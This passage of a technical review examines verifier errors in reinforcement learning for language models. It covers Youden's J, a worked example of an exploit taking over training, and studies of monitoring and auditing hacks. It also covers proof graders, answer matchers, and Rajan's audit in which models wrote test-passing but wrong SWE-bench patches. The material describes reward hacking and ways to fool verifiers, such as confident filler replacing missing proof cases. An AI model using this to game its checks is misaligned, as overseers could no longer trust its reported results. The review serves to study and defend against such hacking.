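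Rad and colleagues extend the model to tasks with several kinds of correct and wrong output. When J is positive, the kind of correct output that was most common at the start gradually replaces the other correct kinds. The remaining wrong outputs spread evenly across the kinds of wrong output, because the verifier is equally likely to accept any of them. Rad and colleagues also add the penalty that many training runs use to keep a model close to a reference copy. The model then settles between the reference and the extreme it would reach without the penalty, so a verifier with negative J leaves it worse than the reference but still sometimes correct.

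### Coding experiments with random errors

To test the prediction, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python tasks with unit tests. They treated the test results as correct and randomly flipped them at chosen rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps with eight outputs per task, and the team repeated every setting five times without the penalty. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate validation tasks on its first attempt.

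| J | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. A slightly negative J almost completely destroyed the model's ability, though the length limit on outputs may have caused part of this. Outputs that exceeded the limit scored zero even if they were on the way to a correct answer, which would have made the real J even lower.

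The claim that errors change only the speed of learning has less support, because the noisier runs were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say they can't tell whether those runs would have caught up.

The two runs with a J of 0.3 show that the kind of error matters as well. The run with only false negatives did better, and the equation of motion explains why. When a model solves few tasks and the verifier never accepts a wrong output, passes are rare, so s is small and each pass counts for more. At a success rate of 12.8%, the equation gives about 2.3 times the speed with only false negatives as with only false positives. (The paper instead cites its formulas for late training, but those favour the run without false negatives, which did worse.)

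### An exploit that grows while J stays positive

The result depends on every wrong output having the same chance of passing, but systematic errors make some wrong outputs more likely to pass than others. The example below shows how much this matters, using figures calculated for this report rather than taken from published work.

Suppose a generator makes an honest attempt at a task in 99% of its outputs and uses an exploit in the other 1%. Honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, and training doesn't change that rate, perhaps because the task is at the limit of the model's ability. The verifier judges every honest attempt correctly but always accepts the exploit. At the start, wrong outputs make up 40.6% of the total, with 39.6% from honest failures and 1% from exploits. The verifier accepts all the correct outputs and, because it accepts the exploits, 1/40.6 of the wrong ones, or about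 2.5%. J is therefore about 0.975, close to perfect.

For the growth of the exploit, take a standard update rule that Rad and colleagues also discuss, in which each step multiplies the probability of a behaviour by e raised to η times its average reward and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The exploit earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average. With t as the number of steps times η, the odds of the exploit against an honest attempt are

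$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \, e^{(1-0.6)t} = \frac{e^{0.4t}}{99}$$

The odds are even when e^{0.4t} = 99, at about t = 11.5.

| t | Outputs using the exploit | Verifier reward | True reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.975 |
| 5 | 7% | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 36% | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 11.5 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 80% | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

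This is reward hacking, and J stays above 0 throughout. J falls only because the generator's outputs change, so we learn little about an exploitable verifier by measuring J before training. Under the previous model's equation of motion, the probabilities of rare outputs change more slowly, so the exploit would take much longer to catch up, but it would still come to dominate.

Training favours the exploit only if it passes more often than an honest attempt. If honest attempts pass 60% of the time, a verifier that catches more than 40% of exploits is therefore good enough. If they pass only 20% of the time, it has to catch more than 80%. Verifiers therefore need to catch a larger share of exploits on harder tasks, where it's also harder to write a complete set of tests.

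The outcome changes if honest attempts improve quickly, because the exploit's advantage shrinks as they do. If the share of honest attempts that fail halves at least every 8 units of t, the exploit never reaches even odds. In the best case, the model can learn to give correct answers as freely as it can learn the exploit. Correct outputs and exploits both earn a reward of 1, so they grow at the same rate while honest failures disappear, and the exploit levels off at about 1.7% of outputs. The exploit takes over only when the model can produce it more reliably than correct answers.

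### When the hacked share grows

In a neural network, the same parameters control every kind of output, so making one kind more likely also changes the others. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) include this effect in their model. They assume that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct output, but also accepts some wrong ones, which they call hacks. The hacked share q is the fraction of accepted outputs that are hacks.

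A model can improve even as hacks make up a larger share of the outputs the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts 50% of outputs and 10% of those are hacks, 45% of all outputs are correct. If acceptance rises to 80% and the hacked share to 30%, 56% are correct. If acceptance then reaches 90% and the hacked share 50%, the figure falls back to 45%. The share of correct outputs falls when the growth in the hacked share outweighs the gain from higher acceptance.

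To find when the hacked share grows, Moya and colleagues give each group of outputs a direction: the change in the model's parameters that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Call these directions v_C for correct outputs, v_H for hacks and v_R for rejected outputs. Under idealised training in very small steps, the hacked share grows exactly when

$$(v_H - v_C)\cdot(v_C - v_R) + q\,\lVert v_H - v_C\rVert^2 > 0$$

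The paper calls the first term leakage. It is positive when the change that makes correct outputs more likely than rejected ones also makes hacks more likely than correct ones. For example, learning to lay out answers neatly might help a model give correct answers, but help it even more to give wrong ones that pass. Leakage can also be negative, which holds hacking back. The second term is never negative. It grows with q because the reward pushes the model more strongly towards hacks when they make up more of the accepted outputs, so hacking can lead to more hacking.

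The researchers tested the formula on a small artificial problem where they could calculate every probability exactly. The verifier accepted two thirds of outputs at the start. Leakage was −1 and the second term was 4q, so the hacked share should initially grow if it started above 25% and shrink if it started below. Correctness fell throughout training when the starting share was 50%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and kept rising when it was 10%. Changing only the features of the rejected outputs made leakage −3, and training from a starting share of 30% then caused no reward hacking.

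In this model, whether a verifier is good enough depends partly on the generator. Flaws that are harmless when the generator rarely exploits them can ruin training when it already exploits them often. The formula also applies only to the current point in training, and the directions change as the generator learns. To check the condition, a developer would need to know which accepted outputs were hacks.

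### What a training record leaves out

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone isn't enough to guarantee that hacks will be found. The record contains every task, output and score, along with the model's parameters and anything calculated from them.

The argument compares two possible worlds, one where everything the verifier accepts is correct and one where some of it is wrong. The verifier gives the same scores in both, so the same random choices lead to the same outputs and the same updates. Any monitor that uses only the training record must therefore raise the alarm in both worlds or in neither, so it is wrong in one of them. Collecting more scores from the same verifier doesn't help, because those scores would also be the same in both worlds.

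A similar argument applies to reducing hacks. If the hacks and the correct outputs swapped places, an adjustment to training that suppresses hacks would suppress correct answers instead. This is true of the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, which limits how far the model can change but works the same way whichever accepted outputs are correct.

The proofs rule out a guarantee for every possible task, but monitors may still work well on particular ones. Someone who understands a task can often read an output and see that it is wrong. In the earlier example of finding the second-largest distinct number, a programmer would notice that the accepted program doesn't remove duplicates. To notice this, the programmer has to know what the task requires, which the scores don't show.

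### Adding correctness labels through audits

An audit supplies the missing information by checking whether an accepted output is correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to correct the training update so that audited hacks become less likely. This correction can also make correct outputs less likely, because the model produces all outputs with the same parameters. Their main method therefore removes the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance is growing. Accepted outputs are either correct or hacks, so if acceptance keeps growing and hacks become rarer, correct outputs must become more common.

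This works only if the correction stays stronger than the verifier's push towards hacks as the model changes. The theorem also assumes that audits are accurate and cover all the hacks the model produces. In practice, auditing a random sample can be enough if it gives a good estimate of which way to correct.

The team tried this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given rule, producing a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and at least one mistake in the others, so copying the hint always passed the check but gave a wrong answer. The team first trained the model on examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, which produced 320 outputs per run. They averaged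 the results over five runs.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Main audit method, all accepted outputs audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Main audit method, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Simple correction, all accepted outputs audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
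| Simple correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Before reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted every correct output and about 56% of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.44. GRPO then almost eliminated correct answers, although a J that high should have led to steady improvement if the verifier's errors had been random.

Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs took only about 72 audits per run and prevented nearly all of the damage. The simple correction, which leaves out the adjustment for acceptance, ended about as well as the main method but improved more slowly. With every accepted output audited, the main method reached 85.0% correct on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the simple correction.

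These conditions favoured audits. The correct answer to every task was known, so the labels had no errors, and the model could already solve 30% of the tasks. But the results suggest that a fast, faulty verifier can score every output if a much better one checks a small random sample. The better verifier may be practical for 72 checks even if it is too slow for millions.

### Verifiers that no generator could hack

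*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is nearly impossible to avoid these problems with a verifier that is simpler than the true reward but never favors a worse policy. The two rewards are called hackable if, for some pair of policies, the verifier reward is higher for the first and the true reward is higher for the second. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the verifier reward can never lower the true reward.

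The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot earns a reward only for the attic, its reward and the owner's values form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If it earns a reward for both the attic and the bedroom, a set of rooms that earns more reward is never worth less to the owner, even though the reward ignores the kitchen.

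That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time. It earns 0.9 on average, less than the 1 it would earn for cleaning only the attic, but the owner gets 1.9 instead of 1. More generally, the main theorem shows that when a model can vary its probabilities freely, the only unhackable verifier rewards are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. This holds even among policies that already score nearly as well as possible.

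Random errors satisfy this strict condition. If c is the share of outputs that are correct, the average verifier reward is

$$ac + b(1-c) = b + Jc$$

When J is positive, the expected verifier reward rises and falls with c, so the two rewards always rank policies in the same order. But the rankings can differ if some wrong answers are more likely to pass than others. Suppose correct answers always pass, wrong answers of type A never do, and wrong answers of type B pass 10% of the time. A model that is correct half the time and otherwise gives type A earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.505 earned by a model that is correct 45% of the time and otherwise gives type B. J also has to be the same on every task, because otherwise a model could gain verifier reward by improving on one task while getting worse by a larger amount on another.

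Useful unhackable rewards do exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a technical condition missing from the original proof and describes the omission as a minor oversight. Language models choose their outputs at random, so a finite list of policies doesn't describe them realistically.

A reward that is hackable in the theorem's sense won't necessarily lead to reward hacking. In the example with types A and B, correct answers earn far more than either kind of mistake, so training would normally favour correct answers. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser one, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a verifier reward that correlates with the true reward on a reference model's outputs is hackable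 if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference model. The verifier in the example with types A and B is not hackable by this standard, but the one in the earlier exploit example is, because the policy that maximises its reward uses the exploit every time.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to prevent reward hacking by limiting either the policies a model can reach or how hard training optimises the reward.

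### Choosing the best of many outputs

A simpler use of a verifier is to sample N outputs from a fixed model and keep the one with the highest score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, model how much this helps. They assume that the true reward G and the verifier's score P follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true reward can then be split into two parts:

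$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, Z$$

Here Z is everything about the output's quality that the score doesn't capture. Choosing the highest P tells us nothing about Z, which still averages zero, so the expected true reward of the chosen output is

$$\rho \cdot \mathbb{E}[\max(P_1, \dots, P_N)] \approx \rho\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

The approximation holds for very large N. With 16 samples, the highest score averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The average gain in true reward is just as large if the verifier is perfect, and half as large if its correlation with true reward is 0.5. In this model, any verifier with a positive correlation helps, and more samples always help more. A weaker verifier needs more samples to match a stronger one. Reddy M and Karmakar give a simple formula for the number, N^{1/ρ²}, but found that it was up to 24 times too high for realistic values of N.

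The model was much less accurate outside its assumptions. In an artificial programming task, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved 32% of a perfect verifier's true reward with 4,096 samples. A language model judging real code had a correlation of 0.12 but achieved 74% with 32 samples, because it tended to rank the best programs near the top. A version of the mathematical model that used ranks instead of raw scores predicted that judge's results with a median error of about 4%.

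You also can't tell from a correlation whether the highest-scoring outputs are exploits. In the normal model, the true reward climbs more slowly with a weak verifier as the number of samples grows, but it never falls. But in the smallest artificial programming task, the true reward of the program a learned verifier chose peaked at around 512 samples and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. Choosing by running the programs reached 0.83 at 2,048 samples. In a larger version of the task, the true reward with the learned verifier levelled off instead of falling.

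Repeated training adds a danger that a single round of selection doesn't have. In the earlier exploit example, the verifier's scores start with a 0.98 correlation with the true reward. If someone samples outputs from the initial model and picks one that passes, it is an exploit only 1.7% of the time, however many they sample. Each round of training updates the model, and the next round samples from the updated model, so the small advantage of exploits compounds until almost every output is an exploit.

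Reddy M and Karmakar also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on Python tasks, using GRPO and a simple learned verifier. The verifier's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.62 over 400 steps. The true reward, which they measured by running the programs, peaked at 0.62 and then fell to 0.06. When they refitted the verifier every 25 steps, using test results for 10% of recent outputs, the true reward ended at 0.40. Training directly on the test results gave 0.46. Each figure comes from a single run.

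## Experiments comparing models as solvers and as checkers

The mathematical models of training take a verifier's error rates as given. When the verifier is a language model without an answer key, researchers have to measure those rates. Many of them have the same language models both solve problems and check solutions, to see which they do better. These experiments test Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation.

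### Measuring the generation-verification gap

The experimenter samples many solutions to each problem and sorts them into correct and wrong, using an answer key or human experts. A model then judges the solutions without seeing the key. The experimenter then calculates p, the share of solutions that are correct; a, the share of correct solutions that the model accepts; and b, the share of wrong solutions that it accepts.

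Comparing the model's judging accuracy directly with p would be misleading. A verifier that accepts everything is right about a share p of the solutions, so it matches the generator's solving rate without checking anything. Song and colleagues avoided this in *Mind the Gap* (2024), an early formal treatment of the generation-verification gap. They measured how much accuracy rises when one keeps only the solutions that the verifier favours. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain is

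$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b} - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,J}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

where J = a − b is Youden's J. A verifier that accepts everything has a J of 0 and a gain of 0.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 40% of the time, filtering raises accuracy to 67%, a gain of 27 points. If the generator is right 90% of the time, the same verifier adds only 6 points, because there are few errors to remove. If it is right 2% of the time, the gain is 4 points, because most of the accepted solutions are still wrong. A small gain therefore doesn't always mean the verifier is poor.

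Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator. On trivia questions it was close to zero. On sudoku only the largest models had a gap, although a short program can check a finished grid almost instantly. A language model has to read the grid and compare the entries itself, and can make a mistake at any point, so a task that is easy to check in theory may still be hard for a particular model to check.

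The gap can also narrow as the generator improves. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models without an answer key, using answers the models had built up together. Accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on average, and the average gap shrank by 26% to 40%.

### Difficulty, generator strength and verifier strength

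Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the effects of the problem, the generator and the verifier. They used 15 language models, each as both generator and verifier, and 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Every model attempted every problem 64 times. The verifiers then judged eight solutions per problem from each generator, four correct and four wrong where possible. Fourteen of the models had between 2 and 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. All are well behind current frontier models.

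Verifiers accepted correct solutions more often on easy problems than on hard ones, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong solutions. This seems to be because the verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. Their own solutions to hard problems were often wrong, and 39.1% of the false negatives on those problems involved such a mistake. A verifier that works this way has to be able to solve the problem, and checking a solution saves it little work over producing one.

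How well a verifier caught errors depended most on the strength of the generator. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the weak generator Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so both were judged on the same problems. Even if the verifier accepted every correct solution, its J would be at most 0.68 for the weak generator and 0.17 for the strong one. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other visible slips. A strong model was more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake, which gave the verifier few visible signs of an error.

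This is a problem for reinforcement learning even if the generator never finds an exploit. Training is meant to make the generator stronger, and a stronger generator's remaining errors are harder to catch. A verifier that is accurate at the start of a run may therefore become less accurate as the generator improves.

Zhou and colleagues compared verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. It equals (1 + J)/2, so guessing scores 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 65%, and on hard verbal reasoning problems the verifiers did worse than guessing. On easy problems it rose steeply once a verifier could solve about 90% of them.

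A better verifier didn't always improve filtering. Replacing a small verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o helped little on the easiest problems, where both accepted nearly all the correct solutions and there was little left to gain. It also helped little on the hardest problems, and when the generator was strong, because both verifiers missed many of its errors. In all these cases, filtering with either verifier raised accuracy by about 10 points at most. Filtering worked best for weak and medium generators. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the lead of Gemma2-27B over the smaller Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

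### Recalling facts and recognising them

Checking a fact takes little reasoning, so if it is easier than producing one, the reason must lie in how the model stores and retrieves what it has learned. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied this with 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist. They trained eight open models on sentences stating each fact, then asked them to supply the answer ("What is the cure?"), to confirm the right answer and to reject a wrong one.

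Models in all four families learned to recognise facts before they could recall them. When training continued on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. The fall in training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not show when the gap between recognition and recall opened or closed.

The researchers also changed the answers in the training sentences partway through. The models soon gave only the new answer but kept accepting both, because the training text contained no statement that the old answer was now wrong. Such a model would systematically reward outdated answers if used as a verifier.

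GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern when tested on real stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise the most obscure facts. They could recognise but not recall facts with better coverage, and could do both for facts with the best coverage. They never reached that last stage for lottery numbers, which few people write about.

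The two experiments supplied candidate answers differently, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the near-zero gap on trivia in *Mind the Gap*. Davidson and colleagues gave the model an answer from outside, and seeing the right one may help it recall something that the question alone did not bring up. In *Mind the Gap* the candidates were the models' own guesses, and a model that has learned a wrong answer is likely to confirm it. The same applies when a model grades itself or a closely related model during training. The choice of wrong answers also matters. Davidson and colleagues point out that "banana" is much easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France.

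Some research has found the opposite pattern, in which models do better at producing than at judging when each ability is compared with that of people. In 2023 Peter West and colleagues called this the generative AI paradox. They found that models could match or beat people at producing text and images but did worse than people at choosing between answers or answering questions about what they had produced. These results show that good output is weak evidence of good judgement, but they don't measure a model's own two abilities on a common scale.

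### Training one skill and testing the other

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model must be able to solve a problem in order to learn to check solutions to it. The problem is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Finding one can be very hard in a large network, while checking one only requires confirming that each step follows an existing link.

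They trained a small language model, Pythia-1B, on pairs of routes, one a valid cycle and the other not. One version had an extra output layer that produced a score. In the other version, the score came from the probability that the model itself gave to the route:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the network, y is the route, π is the trained model, π_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. This second version can also generate routes, so the researchers could test both checking and solving in one model. On new networks, it picked the valid route in 99.3% of pairs, against 98.0% for the version with the extra layer. But when asked to produce a cycle, it never found a correct one, even for the networks in its training data.

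A proof in the same paper shows how this is possible. The score depends on how much a route's probability has changed, not on how large it is. To score every correct route at least δ above every wrong one, the model need only make correct routes about e^{δ/β} times as likely as before. If δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that started with one chance in a trillion of producing a correct route would then have fewer than three in a trillion, and in practice would still never produce one.

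So a verifier doesn't have to be able to solve the task. But this task was chosen because it is simple to check, and a program with the rules built in could label the training pairs. The verifier also only had to pick the better of two routes, and it wasn't tested against a generator searching for invalid routes that score well.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained solving and checking separately on mathematics problems. They rewarded some copies of three Qwen2.5 models for solving problems, and other copies only for correctly judging whether their own solutions were right. They then tested how well each copy solved problems from six benchmarks and how accurately it judged solutions written by a different model.

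| Model size | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to check | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Models trained to check solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. They also wrote shorter solutions. After checker training, the 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter of the tokens it used after solver training. Models that alternated between the two kinds of training scored 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than models trained only as solvers.

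Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve doesn't bring a matching improvement in checking. That holds for the two smaller models, and the mid-sized one became worse at checking. But the largest gained 4.4 points in checking from solver training, almost as much as the 5.0 it gained from checker training. It is hard to tell from only three small models whether the asymmetry would hold at a larger scale. Checker training also still needed a correct verifier, since it used an answer key to decide which judgements to reward.

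### Graders of written proofs

A written proof usually has no final answer that a program can compare with a key, so somebody has to read the argument. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad-level problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 individual steps. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient support or relied on an earlier mistake.

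On almost every problem, when a model judged its own steps, it agreed with the experts about more steps than it had got right. Pandit and colleagues see this as evidence that checking tends to be easier than solving. But the comparison favors checking, because a verifier that accepts every step agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that are right, and so gets the same score as the solver. A higher score shows only that the verifier does better than accepting everything.

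Among separate verifiers, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on single steps, while GPT-4.1 reached 56.2%. The weaker verifiers accepted nearly every step, right or wrong, and often let through claims that the proof had only partly justified. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, and it was no better at catching them itself. More reasoning before each verdict helped, but a majority vote among many quick verdicts from a smaller model did not.

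*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller models can come fairly close to frontier models as proof graders. It compared two frontier models with four smaller open ones on proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or a Youden's J of about 0.53 to 0.75. The smaller models were also less consistent when they judged the same proof three times.

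Most of the difference between the smaller models and the frontier models came from false positives. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 percentage points on average, but rejected correct ones at nearly the same rate. Sometimes they repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. Other times they silently supplied a missing argument and gave the proof credit for it. One of the prompts that helped took advantage of this habit by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

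Using a set of 12 prompts, Naik and colleagues got one of the smaller models to find nearly all of 140 known errors, although it found only 108 with the strictest single prompt. So the model could recognise most of the errors but didn't do so reliably. Some of these prompts, used alone, also caused more than a third of correct proofs to be rejected. A second set of prompts, with a proof accepted if at least 8 of 12 verdicts were favourable, raised Qwen3.5-35B's score on one of the benchmarks from 75.5% to 85.2%, above the frontier models. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) also found that the best cheap judges matched frontier ones on pass-or-fail verdicts. Accepted proofs were more often correct when several verdicts had to be unanimous, but a majority vote accepted more of the correct proofs.

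Assigning partial credit is harder. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which gave 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. Models and experts then graded each from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two experts scored 0.76 against each other. Given only the problem and the solution, the best model scored 0.53 against the experts. Adding a reference solution and marking scheme helped on average, but with ordinary prompting every model still scored below 0.70.

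The test had only 48 solutions, and these models included Gemini 3 Pro, which was no longer among the strongest by late 2026. A better grading method narrowed the difference without changing the model. In this method, the model writes a defence of every possible grade and then repeatedly judges how fair the defences are. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts to 0.63, compared with 0.46 for the best majority vote. The method needs a reference solution, so it can't grade a proof of something that nobody has proved before.

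A grader used for training doesn't need to match human grades exactly. If it grades every solution to a problem one point too low, the error disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. *QED-Nano* (2026), a project to train a small model to write proofs, took this into account when choosing a grader. It found minimal differences between grader models on problems like those in its training data. But the reference grades for that test came from another model, Gemini 3 Pro, so the test would not have revealed an error that all the models shared.

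### How strong the verifier has to be

A verifier's usefulness depends on whether it can recognise the particular errors that the generator makes. The experiments don't support a general rule that it must be stronger than the generator. The Hamiltonian-cycle model could check routes that it had no chance of producing, and small proof graders came close to frontier ones once they had suitable prompts. Information can also make up for a lack of ability, since a grader with a reference solution doesn't have to find its own. But strength matters a great deal when the verifier has no such help and must follow a long argument. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers missed most of the errors of strong generators, and in *Hard2Verify* the models that could catch mistakes were generally the better solvers.

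None of these studies measured whether the verifier would stay accurate when used as a reward in training. The generators wrote their solutions without any reward for fooling the verifier. The people who wrote the errors planted by Ospanov and colleagues followed a marking scheme and had no feedback about which errors a given model missed. In reinforcement learning, a generator could learn to reproduce whatever the accepted wrong proofs have in common, such as a confident sentence in place of a missing case. The verifier may then be less accurate than it was on a fixed set of proofs.

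### Critiques that help people find errors

A person with a model's help may be a better verifier than either alone. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2022, in the experiment with summaries that Leike described. They trained language models to write critiques of the summaries, and people looking for flaws found about 50% more with the critiques than without them. The critiques also helped with summaries that human writers had made deliberately misleading. This is a modest test against an adversary, although the writers weren't learning from repeated attempts.

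The same study compared how well models could tell good outputs from bad ones with how well they could explain what was wrong. Its measurements suggested that even large models sometimes left relevant knowledge out of their critiques. This limits how much such an assistant can help a person, because a flaw that the model detects but doesn't describe is no easier for the person to confirm.

Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI extended the approach to computer code in 2024, using critic models trained with reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the critics' feedback to human critiques in 63% of comparisons on mistakes that had arisen naturally in model-written code. The critics also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they reported some that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject correct code. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic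 alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

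## Audits of verifiers before training

Developers can test a verifier before training a model against it. They keep the verifier fixed, give it outputs whose correctness is known, and count the correct ones it rejects and the wrong ones it accepts. They can then look for weaknesses by producing wrong outputs until the verifier accepts one.

A verifier's error rate on a sample shows how often it fails on outputs of that kind. A successful attack shows that the verifier accepts at least one wrong output, but not how often a generator would produce it. If an attacker gets a wrong program past 22% of test suites, that doesn't mean the suites accept 22% of wrong programs.

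Gupta and Joshi conclude from audits done before training that answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while test suites and judges mostly err by accepting wrong outputs. They found exceptions, and they think the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its type.

### Answer matchers

A program that matches answers against an answer key has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four such programs without needing anyone to label outputs. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a line break or a full stop, so any rejected rewrite is a false negative.

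The four programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were the software library Math-Verify with different settings, and they gave different results for 49.9% of the rewrites. With the library's default settings, spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of the false negatives.

The best score, 95.2%, is somewhat inflated because Xin counted only the kinds of rewrite each program is meant to handle. The program with that score rejected every rewrite that involved a set or an unreduced fraction, and including those would lower its score to about 87%.

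Another program scored 87.3%. It rejected no correct answers but returned no verdict on the rest, usually because it couldn't parse them. It also allowed an error of 0.01%, so it wrongly accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when the correct answer was smaller. Overall it accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers, but that rate alone doesn't show the threshold at 10,000. A generator could earn rewards by estimating large numbers closely instead of calculating them.

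Models don't produce all these rewrites equally often, so Xin's percentages don't predict how many of a model's answers a matcher would reject. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used real model outputs. They collected 8,000 answers to mathematics problems and had GPT-4o label each as correct or incorrect, after confirming on a sample that its labels closely matched human ones. Three common matchers were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct answers. On general science questions they rejected more than 40%. Some equivalences depend on context, as when one answer is in hours and the other in minutes.

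The matchers also missed more correct answers from stronger generators, which can solve problems with longer, more complicated answers. As training makes the model stronger, more of its correct answers may therefore go unrewarded.

### Test suites under attack

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how easily wrong patches can pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model receives a real bug report and must write a patch that passes the project's tests. Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the tests and the start of the developers' own fix, and had it try to write patches that would pass without fixing the bug.

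A patch that passed the tests could be correct, so Rajan compared each one with the developers' fix. If the text differed, another model wrote a script that ran both versions on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan counted a task as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the developers' fix on at least one input. The last column of the table counts only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions.

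| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the real fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

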